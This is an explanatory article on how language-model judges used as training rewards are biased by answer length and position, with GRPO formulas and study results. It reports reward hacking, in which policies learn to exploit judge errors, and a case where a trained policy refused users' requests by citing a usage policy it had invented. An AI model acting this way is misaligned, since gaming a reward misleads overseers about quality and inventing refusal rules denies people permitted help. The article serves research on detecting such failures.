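# Biases of language-model judges used as training rewards, and why inflated scores pass for better quality

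## How a language model's verdict becomes a training reward

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares answers written by a language model. Developers first used judges to test chatbots and now also use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. Each answer receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. When a judge supplies the reward, the algorithm optimizes for the judge's score, while developers care about true quality, such as whether the answer is correct or useful to its reader. Judges make mistakes, and the systematic ones are called biases. For example, a judge may give an answer a higher score because it is longer or sounds more confident, even though it is no better.

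A program can grade some tasks, for example by comparing the result of a sum with an answer key or running code against tests. No such program can grade a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the tasks that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave chatbots in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor measure of quality when many different texts would be good answers. People can grade these answers, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4 as the grader instead and found that it agreed with human votes over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure comes from answers by 2023 chatbots that nobody had trained to score well with GPT-4 as judge, a condition that no longer holds once the judge's scores are used as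 a training reward.

### Forms of judging

Most judges are ordinary chat models with a grading prompt. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the arrangement as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the material to evaluate, $C$ is the prompt around it, and the verdict $\mathcal{E}$ is whatever the model generates from the two together. The formula is almost trivial, but it makes one thing plain: the answer is part of the judge's input. Its wording, its length and its place in the prompt can all influence the text that comes out, whether or not they bear on quality.

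In pointwise judging, the model scores one answer at a time, often from 1 to 10, while in pairwise judging it picks the better of two answers. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. They add that pointwise judging, which needs only one score per answer, can miss small differences between two answers, and that its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results do if the judge model changes.

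Either form can include a reference answer for comparison. A reference-free judge has to assess correctness without one. Developers can also split the verdict with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks one at a time. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write research reports using search tools, and its judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. *SIGMA* (2026) sends the judge each criterion in a separate call, with an instruction to ignore all other qualities of the answer, and uses the mean of the yes/no verdicts as the reward.

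The judge can be the same model as the policy. *SIGMA* uses the policy itself. *PaperGym* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning for all but its smallest model. That model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored its own answers too unreliably, so a 4-billion-parameter model scored them instead. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trains the policy to judge and to answer at the same time. The company claims "highly robust scoring" for this design. Because the judge changes during the run, the same score early and late in training comes from different judges.

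### Two routes from verdict to training

The older method uses preference data. A judge compares pairs of answers, and the developers collect its choices. They can then train a separate reward model, a network that outputs a single number per answer, to predict those choices, and use its output as the reward. Or they can skip the reward model and use preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly towards the preferred answer in each pair. The best-known early case is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. A language model compared answers using written principles, its choices replaced human labels about harmfulness, and a preference model trained on them supplied the reward. The general name for this approach is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

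In the newer route, the judge reads the policy's answers during training and its score is the reward, with no dataset in between. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the single-number reward model with a judge that scores answers using rubrics. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model from StepFun, a pairwise judge compares each answer with a fixed reference, and the developers build a penalty into the judge's output to stop answers from growing ever longer. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes something close to the simplest version. A fixed judge, Qwen3-14B, receives the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and gives a mark from 1 to 10, which the developers rescale to between 0 and 1.

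Several teams combine judges with other reward signals. *GLM-5* (2026) uses fixed rules, trained reward models and language-model judges, on the view that judges are harder to exploit but noisier. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, gives a judge's rubric score nine times the weight of a rule-based check. It presents the check as a guard against reward hacking, in which training raises the judge's score by exploiting the judge's errors while true quality stalls or falls.

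The choice of route affects how much of a judge's error can influence the policy. With a fixed preference dataset, the judge's mistakes are limited to the answers it compared, although a reward model trained on that data will add its own mistakes. With a live judge, the policy can try new kinds of answer throughout training and get a verdict on each.

### What GRPO does with the scores

Most of the systems above turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often four or eight. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

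$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the answers to that one prompt. Answers that score above the mean get a positive advantage, and training makes them more likely and those below the mean less likely. If four answers score 3, 5, 5 and 7, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 1.41, and the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

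So only score differences within the group affect training. If a judge gives every answer two points too many, the result doesn't change, because the mean also rises by two. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, that the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score.

The division by the standard deviation has a less obvious effect. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 9 give advantages of −0.58 for three answers and 1.73 for the fourth. Scores of 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 give exactly the same advantages. If four answers are equally good and the judge leans very slightly towards the one with a cheerful opening, that slight lean drives an update of full strength. Fractional scores like these do occur in practice. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*,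 let the judge choose a whole number from 0 to 9 but took as reward the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, because they wanted finer distinctions between answers. (One variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division.)

GRPO also gives the same advantage to every token, or word fragment, in an answer. It cannot identify which part led to the score. If a good answer ends with a sentence praising the answer, training makes both the reasoning and the praise more likely.

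A pairwise judge fits the same scheme. Liu and colleagues set an answer's reward to the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. A group of eight answers requires 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and training took roughly six times as long. *Step 3.5 Flash* avoids most of this extra computation by comparing every answer with one fixed reference.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

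$$\text{judge score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias term depends on features of the answer. The noise term covers variation unrelated to those features, such as randomness in the judge's text generation, which can give the same answer a 6 on one call and a 7 on the next. Wang and colleagues define a training run as reward hacking when the average bias term is rising while average true quality is flat or falling. If quality and bias are both rising, the score overstates a real improvement, and the excess is reward inflation. The sum is a simplification, since a real judge's biases may interact with each other and with quality, and nobody can observe true quality directly.

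Putting the sum into the numerator of the GRPO formula shows what the policy learns from. Write $q$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$ for quality, bias and noise, with bars for group means:

$$r_i - \bar r = (q_i - \bar q) + (b_i - \bar b) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)$$

A bias that shifts every answer's score equally cancels out, but one that differs between answers counts as much as an equal difference in quality. Bias should therefore matter most when the answers in a group are about equally good, because the first bracket is then close to zero. This may happen on easy prompts, or late in training, once the policy has learned the easy improvements.

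In any single group of answers, the noise term can be as large as the bias term, yet noise can still do much less damage over a whole training run. It might raise the score of a wordy answer in one group and a terse one in the next. Because noise isn't correlated with any property of the answers, its effects largely cancel over thousands of groups. A bias shifts scores in the same direction every time its feature appears, so its effects add up.

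For rewards that are simply right or wrong, Gupta and Joshi give the cost of random error as a formula. If the judge accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers (its false-positive rate) and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With 20% errors in each direction, $J$ is 0.6, so the signal is weaker but still points the right way. At 50% in each direction, $J$ is zero and the policy learns nothing. Policies can still learn when many rewards are wrong. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when trained on clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiments when the rewards for 30%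 of the questions were reversed. Where the number of training steps is fixed, slower learning also means a worse model at the end.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of random and systematic errors in the reward. The researchers call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the question or answer, such as a keyword. They trained policies to add and subtract decimal numbers, with rewards from a program that checked answers against the correct results but made errors the researchers had chosen. Moderate random errors delayed learning but left the final performance about the same. When the program accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write something resembling Python code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy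 fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it, kept most of its arithmetic ability, and stopped improving at a level below that reached with error-free rewards.

Systematically rejecting correct answers did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the program rejected every answer in English, the Qwen policy switched to Chinese and kept learning arithmetic. Wrongful acceptances reward wrong answers, whereas a policy can learn to avoid wrongful rejections and must still answer correctly to earn its reward.

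These planted errors were cruder than one would expect from a real judge. The keyword worked every time, and each run had a single fault, whereas a language-model judge has many weaker ones. Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across a wider set of studies, including some with language-model judges. However, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The direction of the effect looks well supported, but its size for any particular judge isn't established.

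### Comparing with a gold judge

The training score can rise because the policy's answers improve or because the policy exploits the judge, so the score alone cannot reveal hacking. Experimenters therefore use a second judge, called a gold judge, which plays no part in the reward and serves as the best available estimate of true quality. They save copies of the policy at intervals during training, have each copy answer the same prompts, and give the answers to both judges. They then track how the gap between the judges' average scores changes, since an initial gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

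Liu and colleagues, following a method that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, used the large open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They had it grade a collection of answers, then trained smaller judges, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its grades. The small judges then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 training steps, and both the small judge and the gold judge scored the policy on 1,000 prompts held back from training. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached 9 on their scale, the highest possible score, while the gold judge's scores for those policies rose for a while and then fell. A fall in the gold judge's scores while the small judge's scores keep rising is the usual sign of reward hacking.

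How far to trust this comparison depends on the gold judge. Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic, which a program can check exactly, but tasks with an exact checker don't need a language-model judge. For open-ended tasks, Wang and colleagues used one judge's score as the clean score and formed the reward by adding 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The average gap between reward and clean score is therefore half the share of answers flagged for the feature, so the more informative result is the clean score itself, which levelled off or fell in the hacked runs. But the clean judge also has biases, and the policy can exploit them without widening the gap.

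The decomposition shows why. Subtract the gold judge's score from the training judge's score for the same answer, with both on the same scale, and true quality drops out:

$$\text{gap} = (b_{\text{train}} - b_{\text{gold}}) + (\varepsilon_{\text{train}} - \varepsilon_{\text{gold}})$$

Averaging over many answers removes most of the noise, leaving the difference between the two judges' biases. A bias they share doesn't affect that difference. A widening gap between their scores is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a steady gap is much weaker evidence that there isn't one. For example, when Liu and colleagues switched to training with judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores rose along with the training scores, as they would for a policy that was really improving. But when the researchers read about 100 answers from one of the best-scoring policies, they found that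 it was refusing users' requests, citing a usage policy it had invented, and adding a note that the refusal was correct.

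## Judges that prefer longer answers

A judge has a length bias, or verbosity bias, if it scores an answer higher for being longer when the extra text makes the answer no better. This is hard to see in ordinary use because longer answers often contain more content. If a judge picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time, it may be biased, or the longer answers may be better 70% of the time. Researchers can tell these apart by padding an answer without adding content to see if its score rises, or by comparing the judge's choices with people's choices at different lengths.

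### Padding an answer and asking people

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether language-model judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding anything new, and put the rephrased list before the original, so each point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 preferred it in 2 (8.7%). The judges always declared a tie when two answers were identical.

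The test is clean but narrow, since repeating a whole list is an unusually obvious way to pad. GPT-4 looked worse on a broader comparison. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, first had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model had written to the same creative prompt, such as the Hawaii blog post. When the difference in word count was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. They didn't count this as bias, because the longer posts may have been better. So they turned to a public dataset of conversations in which people had already chosen the more helpful of two assistants. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people who had chosen the longer text, and agreed much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of bias is the difference between the two error rates:

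$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose longer})$$

A judge whose errors had nothing to do with length would score zero. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

This measure treats the human choice as correct. People in the dataset also tended to favour longer answers, so if padding impressed both the person and the judge, the judge is marked correct. The measure also treats pairs that differ by three words the same as pairs that differ by three hundred.

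### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Newer judges vary a lot. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but, by design, no better. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o came out at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 at −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answer. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts, so it may well be chance. (One of the paper's summary claims, that all five judges prefer concise answers, contradicts these figures.)

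Judges that grade answers about images also show this bias. For *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) added filler sentences by hand to the answers in 200 samples. They then showed five judges the original and padded versions in both orders. Some of the judges strongly favoured the padded version. A judge passes an item only by choosing the shorter original, so a judge that ignored the padding and picked at random would fail about half the time.

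*MM-JudgeBias* mainly tests whether judges consider the question, image and answer together. Length is a side issue, but one of the paper's main tests may help explain why padding works. Lee and colleagues blanked out the question and image, kept the answer, and measured how far scores fell as a share of the maximum possible drop. The figure was 99% for Gemini 3 Pro but only 20% for GPT-5.1. A judge that still gives a high score without knowing the question must be grading mostly the answer's text, which padding adds to.

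*AudioJudge* (2025) tested judges of spoken answers and found that every judge preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated equal. This barely changed the ranking of the chatbots, because the bias mattered mainly where answers were close in quality, with ties making up only about 20% of the data, and because it didn't favour any particular chatbot. Neither reason is very reassuring in training, since the answers in a GRPO group will often be close in quality and the policy can learn to give longer answers.

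*Reliability without Validity* (2026), however, found almost no length bias in 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, every judge had a length-bias score below 0.011, and 17 scored below 0.005. The researchers warn against generalising, since they used only one grading prompt and one way of measuring length differences. MT-Bench answers also come from different chatbots and often differ clearly in quality, so length may have little influence on the verdict, whereas Soumik's pairs were built so that only length could influence it.

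The bias can also favor shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. To create verbose versions, a language model rewrote solutions to be two to three times as long with the same final answer. One reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Three others showed the same pattern more weakly. The fifth, DeBERTa, showed the opposite pattern, at 49.5% for concise correct solutions and 83.7% for verbose ones. Adding a length penalty to AllenAI-Llama-8B would therefore worsen its existing bias against long answers.

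### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction for length comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the tested model's answers with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that asking a model for shorter or longer answers can change its win rate substantially. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. It scored 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

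Their correction starts by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \cdot \tanh(\Delta L / \sigma)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 50%. The first term is one model's general advantage over the other. In the second term, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $\sigma$ is the typical size of that difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function flattens out, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. The third term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the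 baseline.

The length-controlled win rate is what the fitted formula predicts when $\Delta L$ is zero. Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and a $\phi$ of 1, its answer is longer than the baseline's by one $\sigma$, and the instruction term is zero. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the sum is 0.36 and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero removes the length term, so the sum falls to −0.4 and the chance to 40%, which means that under this formula the model's lead over the baseline comes from its longer answer.

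Correcting for length raised the win rate of an older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places on the leaderboard. A model trained on preferences, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The range of the baseline's win rates under the concise and detailed prompts narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a gain that size could be chance (p = 0.07).

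Setting the length difference to zero produces a prediction of how the judge would rate hypothetical answers as long as the baseline's. The prediction is based on how verdicts varied with length across the model's actual answers. If nearly all of a policy's answers are much longer than the baseline's, few comparisons have a length difference near zero, and the prediction depends heavily on the curve assumed to relate length to verdicts.

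Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. They reduced the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, by keeping $\phi$ close to zero unless the data strongly supported a larger value.

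### Answer length during training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the reward gained in training comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against learned reward models in three settings: general questions with human preference labels (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes as labels (Stack), and dialogues with machine-generated preferences (RLCD). They then sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the rise in reward within each bin:

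$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_k w_k\,\big(\bar R_k^{\text{after}} - \bar R_k^{\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of answers in bin $k$. Dividing by the total rise gives the share of the gain that doesn't come from moving to longer answers. They also trained policies with a reward based only on how close the answer was to a target length, and had a set of language-model judges compare both kinds of policy with the starting model.

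| Setting | Mean tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% is less certain than it looks, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were close enough in length to compare. When the researchers kept the policy closer to its starting point, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. In Stack, the answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so the policy had less to gain by lengthening them. Singhal and colleagues tried several countermeasures, but answers still grew longer than before training in every run that worked. Subtracting a length penalty stopped the policy from learning in two of the three settings.

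Those rewards came from networks trained on preference labels, whereas *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the policy itself as a prompted judge. The model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for the next round of training. Over three successive models, the average answer length rose from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552, and the raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4%.

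Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may have contributed to the wins. They also compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and found the same upward trend. This is some evidence of real improvement, but the sample is small and people tend to like longer answers too. Tests with answer keys don't show the same rise. Between the first and third models, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed at 69%. These results are weak evidence of whether chat answers became more useful, but they make it unlikely that the model had learned much.

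In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of preference training without a length penalty produced answers that were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. Their length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below the raw win rate.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up to the self-rewarding work, controlled length through the choice of preference pairs. The winner was the shortest answer whose score was close to the highest, rather than the highest-scoring answer itself, and the loser was the longest answer whose score was close to the lowest. A parameter $\rho$ sets how close the scores must be. If scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the winner is the shortest answer scoring above 4.2 and the loser is the longest scoring below 3.8. Over four rounds, the average length hardly changed,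 from 1,943 to 2,003 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4%.

The researchers also varied $\rho$ in the last round of a simpler version of the method, which didn't train the judge. With no length control, the raw win rate was 36.1% and the length-controlled one 34.7%. With $\rho$ at 0.3, the answers were 12% shorter, the raw win rate fell to 32.0% and the length-controlled one rose to 35.8%. The two measures therefore rank these models differently, with raw win rate favoring the one that wrote longer answers.

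All these runs date from 2023 and 2024. Developers evidently still expect the problem, since StepFun built a penalty against ever longer answers into the judge for Step 3.5 Flash in 2026. But the penalty doesn't show how much the answers would have grown without it. The growth probably depends a good deal on which judge supplies the reward, because the newer judges differ so much in Soumik's test.

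### The case for longer answers

A serious objection to much of this work is that longer answers often win because they contain more information, which judges should reward. Soumik also built 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges chose the complete answer 88–100% of the time. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis that split win rates into a part unrelated to length and a part due to the amount of information in the answer. The analysis concluded that longer answers win mainly because of the added information.

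That analysis measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given what came before it. Padding that repeats an earlier point adds little entropy, so the measure can distinguish repetition from new material, but it can't tell whether the new material is true, since an invented statistic is at least as unpredictable as a real one. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also describes experiments on very simple problems in which GPT-4 preferred long calculations to short answers even when the calculations were wrong.

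Singhal and colleagues' results offer some support to both sides. In the WebGPT setting, they had the untrained model write eight answers and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons with the model's ordinary answers. The policy trained on the length-only reward won 56% with 118 tokens. So the judges weren't choosing on length alone, and training for length had also changed something else about the answers. The researchers suggest that a second term in the reward, which penalised drifting too far from the untrained model, discouraged repetition and so led the policy to add description instead. If they are right, some of the reward gain that they attributed to length when they binned the answers came from extra content.

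The objection is strongest for answers that nobody has optimised against the judge. Among those, longer answers tend to contain more information, so a judge that prefers them will usually be right. Training can break this link, because a policy can lengthen its answers without adding information, and in the padding tests several judges preferred the longer answer even then.

### What a length correction gets wrong

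Suppose a policy used to answer only the first half of two-part questions and learns to answer both halves. Its answers get both longer and better. The regression has no measure of completeness, so it may attribute part of the improvement to length and then remove that part. Saito and colleagues point out that a judge should take length into account, unlike attributes such as gender or race in studies of fairness.

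Dubois and colleagues' figures show how hard it is to know whether a correction is too strong or too weak. GPT-4 Turbo with the concise prompt scored 41.9% after correction, still below the 50% of its ordinary answers. The short answers may have left out useful things, in which case the remaining gap is deserved, or the regression may have removed only part of the judge's bias. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a separate measure of what the short answers lacked.

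Correcting for length during training carries the same risk. When *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* selects the shortest answer in the top-scoring group, it may pass over a longer answer that scored higher for being more complete. A larger $\rho$ widens the group and makes this more likely.

A policy can also raise its score without lengthening its answers. It can change their formatting or replace a vague sentence with an invented detail of the same length. Dubois and colleagues say developers could add formatting to the regression as another term. In a self-rewarding loop, scores can also rise because the judge becomes more lenient. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that when successive versions of its judge scored answers from the original, untrained Llama model, the average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of training.

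Correcting for length may also leave a judge with little ability to identify the correct answer. DeBERTa, the reward model in *One Bias After Another* that favoured long solutions, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one. After the correction, that figure fell to 46.6%, slightly below chance.

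## Judges that favour an answer for its place in the prompt

A pairwise judge reads two answers in one prompt. It has a position bias if it tends to pick the answer in a particular position, whatever the answers contain. A policy can make its answers longer but can't choose their position, so position bias affects training differently from length bias. *Split and Merge* (2023) points out that the problem doesn't arise when a judge scores each answer alone.

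### Measuring the bias

The basic test is to show the judge the same pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 23.8% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and GPT-4 for 65.0%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first slot. Part of Claude-v1's preference was for the label "Assistant A", because it favoured the second slot when the researchers renamed the assistants. The test was hard, since even people couldn't always tell the answers apart. Peiyi Wang and colleagues also reported position bias in 2023. *Reliability without Validity* puts the share of verdicts that flipped in early studies, including that one, at 25% to 50%.

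A flipped verdict doesn't prove bias, because a judge that answered at random would also flip half the time. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik's later paper has the same main title), therefore used three measures on 15 judges. Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees an identical prompt several times. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which it picks the same winner in both orders. Preference fairness measures which slot benefits from the inconsistent verdicts. Their formula for two answers simplifies to

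$$\text{preference fairness} = \frac{n_2 - n_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of inconsistent pairs that favoured the first and second slot. It runs from −1 (always the first slot) to 1 (always the second).

Results for Claude 3 Haiku show why all three measures are useful. On a set of software development tasks, its repetition stability was 0.90, its position consistency 0.23 and its preference fairness 0.75. Its verdicts were fairly stable when prompts were repeated, but in about three quarters of the pairs they depended on the order of the answers, nearly always favouring the second slot. On MT-Bench, the same judge's preference fairness was only 0.18. GPT-4 very slightly favoured the second slot on MT-Bench (0.02) and favoured the first on the software tasks (−0.13). A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one set of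 tasks and apply the same correction to all others.

### Judges of 2026

The bias is much smaller in the newest judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the answers in 439 pairs and also sent each original prompt twice. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed on swapping. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for five judges released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was above 20 points for both of the older judges they tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and reached 37 for one of them.

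*Reliability without Validity*, an evaluation from earlier in the year, found a wider spread. It measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half, so a judge with no preference scores 0 and one that always picks the same slot scores 0.5. Across 21 judges, the values ran from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Smaller and cheaper models tended to do worse, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made some score worse than they would in normal use. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992, so checking only whether judges repeat their verdicts would have ranked the most biased judge first.

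Some of the published figures are hard to use because the samples are small. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won most of the verdicts on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance.

Position bias may also return as developers look for cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which output a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. A language-model judge from 2026 costs a median of 37 times as much as these models. All eight had a position bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order of the answers. The order changed up to 24 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain. One of the models, Clef, is built on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed little position bias when used as an ordinary judge. The researchers couldn't tell whether the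 difference came from the extra training, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation.

### Why close calls depend on the slot

A simple model makes the mechanism clear. Suppose the first answer is better than the second by $q$, as the judge sees it, and the first slot is worth a fixed bonus $b$. Then

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(q + b)$$

where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function. If the judge had no randomness and simply picked the first answer whenever $q + b$ was above zero, its verdict would flip on swapping exactly when the quality gap was smaller than the bonus. A clearly better answer wins from either slot.

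Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use a version of this model that also allows ties. When the order is swapped, the bonus changes sign but the quality gap doesn't. Let $\ell_1$ be the log-odds that a given answer wins when it comes first, and $\ell_2$ the log-odds that it wins when it comes second. Then

$$q = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\ell_1 - \ell_2}{2}$$

With only one order, the judge's verdicts reveal only $q + b$, so a strong answer and a favoured slot look the same.

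Shi and colleagues found that verdicts were less consistent when two chatbots were closer in quality, but their measure of quality partly guarantees this result. They calculated the quality gap from the judge's own win rates and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win for each chatbot. Frequent inconsistency therefore pushes the win rate towards 50%, which makes the chatbots look equally good.

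The evidence from Lukassen and colleagues is better because they took each decision model's confidence from the original prompt alone. Across most of their tests, including the swap, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Verdicts flip more often when the judge can detect little difference between the answers, even if the actual difference is large. In *Reliability without Validity*, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct but it is often hard to tell which. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that agreed most with JudgeBench's labels, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

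The answers in a GRPO group, like the pairs in Zheng and colleagues' test, come from one model and are likely to be closer in quality than the pairs in most benchmarks. A judge that flips 6 verdicts in 100 on a benchmark may well therefore flip them more often during training.

### The pairwise reward and its cost

For an answer $y_i$ in a group of $G$, the win-share reward that Liu and colleagues used with their pairwise judge is

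$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

Each comparison produces one win and one loss, so the mean training reward in a group is always one half, whether the answers get better or worse. To track the policy's progress, the researchers had the judge compare its answers with GPT-4o's during validation.

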